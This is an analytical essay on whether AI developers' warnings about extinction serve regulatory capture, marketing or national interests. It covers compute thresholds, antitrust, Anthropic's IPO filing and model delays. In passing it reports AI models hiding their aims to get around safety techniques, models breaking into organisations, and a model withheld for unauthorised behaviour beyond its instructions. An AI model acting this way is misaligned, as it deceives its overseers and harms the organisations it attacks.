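Most of this record fits a familiar self-interest, with companies supporting regulation in general but opposing the specific rules that would bind them. That motive differs from the one in the accusation. A company that wants light regulation has a reason to play down the risk of extinction, because frightened legislators tend to write stricter laws. The moat explanation fits Anthropic, which has supported several binding rules, much better than it fits OpenAI, Google or Meta.

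### Whom the thresholds would exempt

Legislators usually decide which AI developers to regulate by the amount of computation used to train their models, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A threshold of 10^26 FLOPs is ten times as high as one of 10^25.

| Rule | Developers it covers | Developers it exempts |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | Those training a model with more than 10^26 FLOPs at a cost above $100 million | Those below either threshold, unless they heavily modify a covered model |
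| SB 53 (California, signed 2025) | Those above 10^26 FLOPs, with the heaviest duties for those with revenue above $500 million | Those below 10^26 FLOPs |
| FRONTIER Act (bill in the House of Representatives, 2026) | Those above 10^26 FLOPs | Those below 10^26 FLOPs |
| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | Those above 10^25 FLOPs that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Those below the FLOP threshold or below both money thresholds |

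None of these rules resembles the first version of the hypothetical law, which forced a company with $20 million in revenue to close. A start-up that can spend $100 million to train one model can probably afford a few million dollars for audits. It might still struggle with delays or legal uncertainty, which a compliance budget doesn't include.

Anthropic's thresholds have nevertheless become the centre of the dispute. On 17 October 2026 Sacks said that a draft bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress and that its threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Today's frontier models use about 10^27 FLOPs, a hundred times that threshold, according to HotAir's hostile opinion piece *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). California and New York both set their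 thresholds at 10^26.

Sacks would be right if computing power were the only test, because training at a fixed number of FLOPs gets cheaper as chips improve, and a threshold that covers five companies today could cover fifty in a few years. But the framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June also has thresholds for revenue and research spending. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending would be exempt however large its model was. The FRONTIER Act, as Broadband Breakfast describes it, uses computing power alone and would cover that start-up if it trained above 10^26 FLOPs. On this point Anthropic's public proposal is less strict on start-ups than the bill, even though the bill's computing threshold is higher. If the draft in Congress leaves out the revenue and spending thresholds, Sacks has found a serious gap between what Anthropic proposes in public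 and what it asks legislators for.

The framework could harm some competitors. Anthropic suggests that regulators might later replace the FLOP threshold with one based on capabilities, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train. That could subject more companies to the rules, depending on whether the financial thresholds also changed.

Size thresholds also do little for large developers that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company can restrict a model on its own servers if an agency orders it to, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded, so a rule that lets the government reverse a release is much harder for an open-weight developer to satisfy. If such developers stopped releasing their best models, smaller companies that build on those models would suffer too, even though the law exempted them. This is close to Ng's original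 worry, and Amodei's assurances about small firms don't fully answer it. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models while addressing their particular risks, but the difficulty will remain unless the rules spell out how.

### Liability and the power to block a model

In a September 2026 column for Townhall, the conservative columnist Erick Erickson draws a useful distinction between audits and liability. Audits are a fixed cost, which favours large firms, whereas liability grows with the damage a product does. He argues that Anthropic wants audits and avoids liability. Erickson discloses that he asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to assemble the case and that it wrote almost all of the column. This doesn't make the distinction wrong, but Claude's conclusion that Anthropic is seeking regulatory capture is an interpretation of the public record, like anyone else's, and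 not an insider's admission.

Sacks also accused the companies of wanting an approval process that would replace product liability. But under Anthropic's framework, a company that follows the federal rules would get no immunity, safe harbour or presumption in its favour under state law. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei repeated the point in November and wanted states to remain free to pass stricter rules. A company seeking rules to keep out competitors would probably have asked for protection from lawsuits, which is among the most valuable things a regulator can offer.

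In June 2026 Amodei went further. He compared frontier models to aeroplanes and said the government should be able to block or reverse the release of those that fail safety tests, according to Turan (2026), in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*. The same month, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, report that the government lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) notes that Amodei had been calling for something close to this just before it happened.

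Anthropic kept asking for such powers after experiencing one. UA.News' *Anthropic proposes courts block dangerous AI models* reports that in a letter to Newsom on 15 October, the company proposed letting California officials ask a court to block a dangerous model. This is some evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic knew it could be the first company affected. But it also had a selfish reason to prefer a law to the informal pressure it had just faced. Under its framework, an agency would have to treat all developers consistently, and companies could challenge the agency's decisions in court. Anthropic doesn't support every strict rule, since in the same letter it opposed compulsory "kill switches" that would shut a model down completely.

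The fullest version of its demands came on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation:

- risk assessments before companies train new frontier models or use them internally;
- compulsory testing and auditing;
- outside evaluators with the same access as employees;
- a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build its successors;
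- a link between how fast capabilities advance and how good the safeguards are.

HotAir reports that an agency could block the training or use of models that became too capable without adequate safeguards, even if they posed no imminent danger.

The waiting period would last 60 to 90 days at first. It would slow a leading company most, because the leader has the best model to use in its research and loses that advantage while it waits. Critics disagree about whether Anthropic is ahead or behind. Sacks describes it as half of a duopoly that wants to shut others out. A social-media user quoted by HotAir thinks the company has fallen behind and wants its competitors to wait for it. These explanations need different evidence, so a critic has to choose between them.

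InfoCom reports that Anthropic planned to try a waiting period of only 14 days itself. A sceptic could conclude that Anthropic wants the law to impose on rivals what it won't impose on itself, although the law would bind Anthropic too. But a company that feared falling behind its rivals might also choose a short waiting period for itself while being willing to accept a longer one that applied to everyone.

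The parts of Amodei's plan that best fit a commercial motive concern foreign competitors. He wants the US to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off remote access to data centres from there, and act against distillation (training one model on another's answers). These measures would burden Chinese rivals much more than Anthropic. HotAir reports that American companies now depend on Chinese open-weight models that are up to 30 times cheaper, so Anthropic could gain a lot if those models fell behind.

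Capture can also happen through the people who enforce a rule. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, have personal and financial ties to Anthropic. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An evaluator with that much to lose could hesitate to offend its client. Anthropic acknowledges the general danger in its framework and suggests pooled or public funding, declarations of conflicts of interest, and random assignment of evaluators in high-stakes cases. Critics can fairly judge the company by whether it supports these sensible safeguards when legislators write the details.

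A company risks little by asking for a law that Congress is unlikely to pass. Trump had dismissed calls for regulation, and legislation had largely stalled. But Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, published on the day of the November essay, that Democrats would take control of both houses of Congress in January and that their leaders wanted to act on AI. Amodei's request therefore carried more risk for his company than Altman's had in 2023, though Trump could still veto a bill.

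### A joint slowdown and antitrust law

Companies could also protect themselves by agreeing with each other to slow down. But in the US, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to delay better products could break that law, just as one to raise prices could.

Such an agreement could be very profitable. Suppose that two AI companies each spend $4 billion a year on new models, mostly to avoid losing customers to each other. If only one halves its spending, its customers leave. If both do, each saves $2 billion, and customers pay the same price for slower improvement because they have no better product to switch to.

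The companies would save this money whether or not AI was dangerous, so their wish for a joint slowdown is by itself little evidence of whether they think it is. Two companies that sincerely feared a disaster would face the same problem, since neither could slow down alone without falling behind the other.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes this as a request for an antitrust waiver and says that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed variations of the plan within hours. Objections came from both the left and the right. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption request a ruse.

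Within about a week, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that the alleged victims include paying subscribers. American courts generally require evidence of an actual agreement, and executives praising the same idea in public may not amount to one. Still, the lawsuit makes it harder for Sacks to claim that the companies were only pretending to have an antitrust problem. He himself suggested that they simply "agree not to build" superintelligence,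 which is the kind of deal the plaintiffs object to.

A cartel also needs customers to have few alternatives. HotAir, which treats Amodei's plan as a scheme to keep competitors out of the market, reports that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI was only 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index in November. If American companies slowed down while Chinese companies did not, customers could switch to Chinese models. The plan would protect American companies only if export controls or other barriers kept Chinese models well behind or out of the market. The cartel theory therefore depends much more on the measures against China than on the audits and waiting periods its proponents usually attack.

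A law that sets the same pace for everyone would make a private agreement unnecessary. American courts also generally protect companies that lobby for a law, even when they hope it will hurt their competitors. Amodei's November essay is mainly about such legislation. If Congress passed it, elected politicians would choose the terms and the public could see them, but Stigler's warning would still apply because the companies would have lobbied over its details.

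### Could the motive reach academics?

A company's wish for favourable rules can explain much of what it asks for, and perhaps how loudly it warns. It is a poor explanation for what executives privately believe, and some of them voiced their concerns before their companies existed. Still, outsiders should not treat warnings from several chief executives as fully independent evidence, because the executives share a commercial interest.

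The motive would undercut the argument from independent agreement only if it influenced academics who own no part of these companies. Some professors consult for AI companies, depend on them for computing power, or hope their students will get jobs there. These ties give them a stake, which a critic can check for person by person. Academics without such ties still learn about the newest systems largely from what companies publish, so if companies exaggerated their models' abilities, honest academics could become worried for bad reasons. Companies and their lobbyists can also quote the academics whose warnings suit them and ignore the rest.

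If AI companies quoted worried researchers selectively, more people would hear the warnings, but this would not cause the researchers to believe them. A more serious possibility is that companies exaggerate the risk, but that should produce signs, such as academics becoming less concerned when they test the models themselves. Exaggeration is also hard to reconcile with the anonymous surveys, in which academics and industry researchers gave the same median estimate of the risk. The warnings of 2023 did not noticeably raise that estimate.

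A better test is to look at the policies supported by academics who worry about AI risk. If these academics were carrying out the companies' strategy, even unknowingly, they should mostly ask for rules that help the companies, but they often ask for rules that the companies oppose.

Hinton, Bengio and Russell all supported SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. Liability of the kind it proposed tends to burden large companies more. A start-up that causes a billion dollars of damage will go bankrupt long before it has paid in full, whereas a company worth hundreds of billions can pay it all. Compulsory insurance would change this, because a small company might not be able to afford the premium.

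The pause that Bengio and Russell called for in a 2023 open letter would also have hurt the leading company. It covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, so OpenAI would have had to stop while its rivals caught up. This gave some of those rivals a reason to support it. Musk signed the letter in the same month that he incorporated his own AI company, which had no model to pause. He had a motive to slow the leader, but most academics weren't competing at all.

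A ban on developing superintelligence, which Hinton and Bengio backed in 2025, is harder to assess. It would save the leading companies the cost of competing to build it, but it would also let cheaper rivals catch up with the best permitted models and prevent the leaders from profiting from more powerful ones. Amodei evidently doesn't want a ban, since in November 2026 he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that AI safety experts found his plan too weak and that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders were proposing to outlaw superintelligence.

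Companies and academics agree on some measures, including independent testing and public reporting of risks. Under Yandle's theory, academics could make the public case for regulation while company lobbyists steered legislators towards audits and away from liability or limits on training. The resulting law could protect the leading companies even if the academics were sincere and right about the danger. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, concludes that the government should regulate AI but should not leave the design of the rules to Anthropic and OpenAI.

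## Are the companies' warnings a form of marketing?

A company can profit from a warning even if no legislature acts on it, and critics describe two ways this could happen. Warning that a product could end civilisation implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which could attract customers and investors. Talk of extinction could also draw journalists' and officials' attention away from the harms AI already causes.

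### Danger as an advertisement

In 2021, Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, gave critics a word for the first idea. He used "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its technology but predicts harm instead of benefits. Vinsel was mostly complaining about academics and journalists, such as those who believed social media companies' boasts about their power to manipulate people. Applied to AI, his idea suggests that an executive who warns about superintelligence is also claiming to be able to build it, and that a professor who repeats the warning gives the company a free endorsement.

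*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes and rejects the theory that the companies' warnings are marketing. According to this theory, the warnings help sell AI by implying that a system clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough to run a customer's office. David Sacks has also complained that alarming studies accompany the launch of new models.

In September 2026 the Associated Press asked what the companies had to gain, in a report the Los Angeles Times ran as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, thought their calls for caution were meant to please investors. He said that if the two companies looked like the safest choice, they could draw money and computing deals away from smaller competitors.

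Rolfes describes a company advertising how careful it is, whereas Alexander's customer responds to advertising about how powerful the models are. Any frightening story about its models helps a company that advertises their power, but a company that advertises its care looks bad when its models misbehave, so it should want to keep stories of misbehavior quiet.

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google disclosed similar break-ins only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Anthropic's announcement works better as an advertisement for the power of its models than for the company's care, but it came nine days after OpenAI admitted to the attack on Hugging Face, when keeping quiet had become riskier for all AI companies.

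If frightening people reliably sold AI, other companies should be doing it too. Nvidia, which makes the chips, would gain as much as anyone if people believed AI was immensely powerful. Yet the Associated Press reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told President Trump there had been too much alarmism. The comparison is imperfect, because a slowdown could reduce Nvidia's sales whichever AI company did best.

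### What the founders said before they had companies

A founder who was worried before having anything to sell can't have invented the worry as a sales pitch. The clearest case is Shane Legg, who finished his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. In its closing pages he wrote that a superintelligent machine would have nearly absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster. Investors had little interest in such machines at the time, and most AI researchers thought the subject was eccentric.

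Sam Altman's record is less clear. He published his blog post about superhuman machine intelligence as a threat to humanity in February 2015, while running the start-up investor Y Combinator. In May he wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. His warning therefore came only three months before an early version of the business idea, and OpenAI launched that December. The subject had also become more fashionable by the time of his post, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists Musk among those who drew attention to it in 2014.

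Dario Amodei's record begins on 27 October 2013, when he took part in a long recorded conversation about strategy with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded to work on the dangers of superintelligence. Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, with no AI company and no job in the technology industry. He took the subject seriously enough to spend hours arguing about it, though that doesn't mean he shared all the institute's fears.

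The institute introduced Amodei and its two other guests that day as members of the effective altruism community. The early date therefore makes him seem more sincere but less independent. If he picked up the worry from this network, whose agreement critics already discount, his warning adds little to the argument from independent agreement, even if it is sincere.

In June 2016, while at Google, Amodei published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Paul Christiano and four others. The paper is about accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because that is the quickest route across the room, though supporters often cite it as an early warning. The six researchers explicitly preferred such examples to extreme scenarios. The paper would have been an odd advertisement, since it dwells on how learning systems could fail at housework. It is good evidence that Amodei worked on safety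 before he had a company, but weak evidence that he feared extinction.

### Checking Scott Alexander's argument

Alexander uses this history to argue that theories of a corporate plot are "clearly false". He says that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

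Alexander correctly reports his figures for outside experts, which come from the AI Impacts survey of December 2024. But few of the respondents worked at frontier companies, so the survey can't show that outsiders are "just as concerned" as company staff. The survey also measured what researchers believe, and Alexander goes from that to a claim about who is more likely to warn publicly, which he supports only with examples.

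He writes that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, two sentences after saying that Hinton quit Google. Hinton had worked there for a decade. He also says that Bengio regrets his life's work, which is close to what the New York Times reported about Hinton in May 2023; Bengio told the BBC that he felt "lost". These errors don't support the marketing theory, because Hinton has made his best-known warnings since leaving Google, the company they would have advertised.

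The second point is better supported, though "the exact same warnings" is too strong. In a 2017 podcast that Alexander quotes, Amodei described his work at OpenAI as mainly technical safety. He also feared that competing organisations would neglect safety and hoped they could be made to cooperate. That is close to what he asked for in 2026.

Alexander also retells a New Yorker story about Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired that year as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI labs to prevent a catastrophic arms race. According to Hedley, Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. If Hedley remembers this accurately, Brockman did not yet see talk of catastrophe as a way to raise money.

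### A sincere belief that also pays

A critic can accept this history and still think that marketing plays a part. Someone may sincerely adopt a belief in 2013 and find ten years later that it has become useful. They then have less reason to question it, more reason to repeat it, and some freedom to choose when to do so. Investors may also have preferred founders who both worried about the technology and planned to build it. This explanation doesn't require anyone to have lied, so an old transcript showing that someone already held the belief doesn't refute it.

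*Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches post by a software developer who uses Anthropic's products, makes the case that AI companies time their warnings to commercial events. Its first example is from 2019, when OpenAI called its model GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full. OpenAI had almost nothing to sell then, but it received $1 billion from Microsoft five months later. Most of the other examples come from 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing, and on 4 June its co-founder Jack Clark published a co-written essay about AI that builds itself. Amodei's first essay on slowing down came out on 12 September, ten days before the launch of Claude Opus 5.5. His second came out on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading.

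The developer admits to having no proof that anyone planned this, but thinks the pattern makes proof unnecessary. However, the pattern could easily be a coincidence, because Anthropic had so many commercial dates that autumn. The post names four between 1 September and 30 November: a model launch on 22 September, the public filing for the listing on 26 October, more launches on 9 November and the listing itself on 19 November. Of the 91 days in that period, 70 were within eleven days of at least one of these dates. An essay published on a randomly chosen day would have had a 77% chance of coming that close, and two such essays would have had a 59% chance of both doing so.

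The three-day gap between the June filing and Clark's essay is harder to explain as a coincidence in a busy schedule. Still, one close pair of dates picked out afterwards is weak evidence. Internal publicity plans would be stronger evidence, and so would showing that the company says less about danger when the subject hurts sales.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies must file before first selling shares to the public, became available on 26 October. It gave investors an unusually good chance to see how Anthropic describes danger when it is legally responsible for its words, because shareholders can sue over false statements or the omission of serious risks.

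*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people within the company shared this concern. Anthropic said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, so the company might become worse at measuring whether they were safe. It also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a large enough AI disaster.

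The section on risks in Anthropic's IPO filing takes up 93 of 335 pages. SpaceX's took up 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives the section's length as 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta. Length alone is weak evidence of what a company believes, because lawyers add risks to protect it from lawsuits. Jay Ritter, who studies share listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose many risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

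Anthropic presented the dangers of AI to investors as threats to its business. It said that even an accident at another company could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic. Mowshowitz, a blogger who is himself very worried about AI, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his close reading of the filing, that the company mentions existential risk only briefly, plays down the danger and tries to sound as normal as possible. Anthropic would have had little reason to tone down the danger if investors found it attractive.

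Anthropic's founders did use caution as a selling point. In their letter to prospective shareholders, they wrote that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Amodei's public essays also cover both. He opened his September essay with his belief that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, which is a more obvious advertisement for the technology's power than the paragraphs about risk.

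Anthropic's revenue helps show how much caution might cost it. The company earned $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that most customers pay according to how much they use its models. These customers can move their work to a rival that releases a better model. Mowshowitz thinks this already happened in the third quarter, when revenue growth slowed to 45% and customers disliked several of Anthropic's models. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

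### The price of holding back a model

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The delay could last longer if the work on safety and security went badly.

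The company was also moving more than 100 people, including senior leaders, from building models to safety work, on top of several dozen who had already moved. That is about 2% of its roughly 5,300 employees, but a much larger share of the few who can train a frontier model. Amodei argued that six weeks is a long time when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. He also wrote of "costly delays" in launching models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

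Amodei didn't publish the cost, but the revenue figures allow a rough estimate. Anthropic earned $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second. Suppose that all its growth came from new models, that growth continued at this rate, and that the delay pushed it back by six weeks. Revenue would then be about 16% lower than without the delay, or about $2.7 billion a quarter at the third-quarter level. The real loss is probably smaller, since customers also increase their use of existing models. However, the estimate leaves out customers who switch to a rival and never return.

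Anthropic could easily afford this. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and raised another $81 billion when it listed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. At a valuation of around $1.3 trillion, that rise is worth roughly $90 billion, more than thirty times the estimated loss for a quarter.

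The $90 billion rise shows only that shareholders were not alarmed, and should not be treated as a reward for caution. Tech Trenches points out that the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy the shares. Investors had also known about the delay for a month, because Anthropic had said in the October filing that it was postponing a training run "for more than a month" to protect the model from theft.

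The developer behind Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. This objection is weaker because a false statement in the October filing would be legally dangerous, and the developer accepts for that reason that Anthropic probably did move something. But Anthropic still decides when the work is good enough to resume, and it kept releasing products on time, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

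A better example of a sacrifice is Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Four months is long enough for competitors to catch up, although the estimate of the lost lead is his own.

OpenAI has held back too. In late September it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, saying it had to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. Anthropic had launched Opus 5.5 the week before, and Mowshowitz still considered it clearly the best model available in late October, so the delay weakened OpenAI's competitive position. OpenAI also paused training of its most advanced models. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Associated Press that the public wants assurance about safety and that providing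 it starts with AI companies' own conduct.

A company with no fear of human extinction might also have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Business customers don't want a model that goes beyond its instructions, and a second attack like the one on Hugging Face could have led to lawsuits. Anthropic's delay also protected its most valuable property, the model itself, from theft. Such measures are weak evidence that a company believes in existential risk, because many of them also make commercial sense.

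The delays are also small compared with the danger that the companies describe. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes Amodei's essay but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Amodei can answer that a company which stopped alone would let less careful rivals take the lead. An executive who wants to keep selling could say the same, so the six weeks of delay are weak evidence of whether a company is worried or merely prudent.

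### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that existential risk was again pushing aside dangers that already exist. Her example was military AI, which she said is already used to kill people. The news agency also mentions mass surveillance and data centres' effects on the environment, which the companies would rather not answer questions about. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee, by contrast, fears existential risk himself and thinks the companies' talk about it uses up political energy that could have forced them to act.

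Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuild the distraction claim as a formal argument. Its first premise is that discussion of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment;
- technology executives dominate debates about policy while asking to regulate themselves;
- companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
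- politicians write laws about future AI.

The second premise is that these effects distract people from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. But they find no evidence that warnings caused the rise, and think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT led to both the investment and the warnings. This also weakens the idea that companies warn of danger to advertise their products, since the investment would probably have come without the warnings.

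They accept that executives are prominent in policy debates, but attribute this to the companies' wealth. The tobacco and energy industries also had great influence over policy, and usually played down the risks of their products. They also point out that Newsom signed bills about deepfakes in the same year he vetoed SB 1047. The second premise fails if attention isn't a fixed quantity, because concern about one danger can lead people to notice others. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, money spent on removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

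Their weakest answer concerns the third effect. They found little evidence that companies consistently steered discussion towards future risks, and cited Google's response to an embarrassing image generator in 2024. But in autumn 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were steering it that way, in essays and before the United Nations. One of the seven researchers, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so critics may want evidence from other sources.

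Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, supplied some evidence in 2025 in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. They randomly assigned participants to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. They then asked how worried participants were about various risks.

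Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but didn't make them less worried about present harms. Participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. Random assignment makes this much better evidence than a comparison of news coverage before and after a famous warning, because the headlines were the only systematic difference between the groups.

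The experiments can't fully settle Shoker's claim. Although people can worry about two problems at once, newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. Reading a few headlines is also different from hearing about extinction for months. To test her claim directly, researchers would have to measure how editors and politicians divide their time.

Coverage of Anthropic's delay suggests that warnings about losing control of AI may draw attention to present harms that look like early cases of it, but not to other harms. KTVU followed the news of the delay with a list of recent incidents, including break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The warning thus gave the broadcaster a reason to remind viewers of damage the companies had already done. The list did not mention surveillance, military targeting or data centres.

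### People with nothing to sell

Marketing can partly explain when and how loudly companies warn, so their statements deserve less weight. But it cannot directly explain the warnings of people who have no shares, products or employer to promote. Some of those people now spend much of their time attacking the companies. A few days before Anthropic's listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters on the day of the listing.

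Many of these opponents come from the same community that Amodei met in 2013, so they are better evidence of sincerity than of independence. Academics outside that community could still be spreading the companies' message without knowing it, which was Vinsel's original complaint. That is less plausible for those who were concerned before the companies had much of a message. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, Alexander's early list of concerned scientists, quotes a 2014 blog post by David McAllester, a computer scientist in Chicago. He wrote that most academics in his field dismissed talk of real success in AI, but that the uncertainty made it prudent to think about how to keep such machines friendly. He expected their early stages to be safe. In 2016, when OpenAI was a small non-profit and Anthropic did not exist, the typical researcher in the first AI Impacts survey put the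 chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%.

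## Do national interests reward warnings about AI?

A country can gain from warnings about AI even if no company does. A country whose AI companies are behind can catch up if warnings slow the leader. The leading country can cite danger as a reason to keep chips and models from its rivals. A middle power with little chance of winning the race can gain diplomatic standing by bringing the rivals together to discuss the danger.

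| Country's position | Which governments would warn | What they would ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Behind | Those close enough to catch up | A slowdown by the leader and no limits on themselves |
| Ahead | The leader, more loudly as a rival catches up | Limits on the rival and freedom at home |
| Convener | Those on good terms with the main rivals | Summits, declarations and new institutions, preferably at home |

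### Trump's "hoax" claim

President Trump has made the best-known claim that warnings help the country that is behind in AI. On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that "the only one that is happy about it is China" (printed in full in TechRadar's *'Whoever wins AI, wins!' Trump warns 'traitors and leakers' to 'beware'*). In another post, quoted in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

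Trump is right that China could benefit from an American slowdown, because Chinese companies would have time to close the gap if only their American competitors stopped. But that benefit doesn't show that China organised the warnings about AI or that the warnings are false.

When a reporter asked about Amodei's essay, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The Greek site Enikos' *Κίνα* reports that Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Guardian that the Chinese government sees such calls as an attempt to lock in the American lead. If the government wanted to use the warnings to slow America down, we would expect it to welcome them.

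This evidence has a weakness, because Amodei also asked the US in his essay to keep restricting chip sales to China. The Chinese government might have been friendlier to a proposal without that demand. It could also encourage the warnings secretly while denouncing them in public. But that claim requires evidence, such as payments or fake accounts, and Trump offered none.

Trump soon contradicted himself. Before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). If that was China's position, its government agreed with Trump rather than with the people calling for a slowdown.

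At that summit, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xi said AI should always stay under human control. When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked for coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese account of the meeting doesn't describe any specific safety mechanism.

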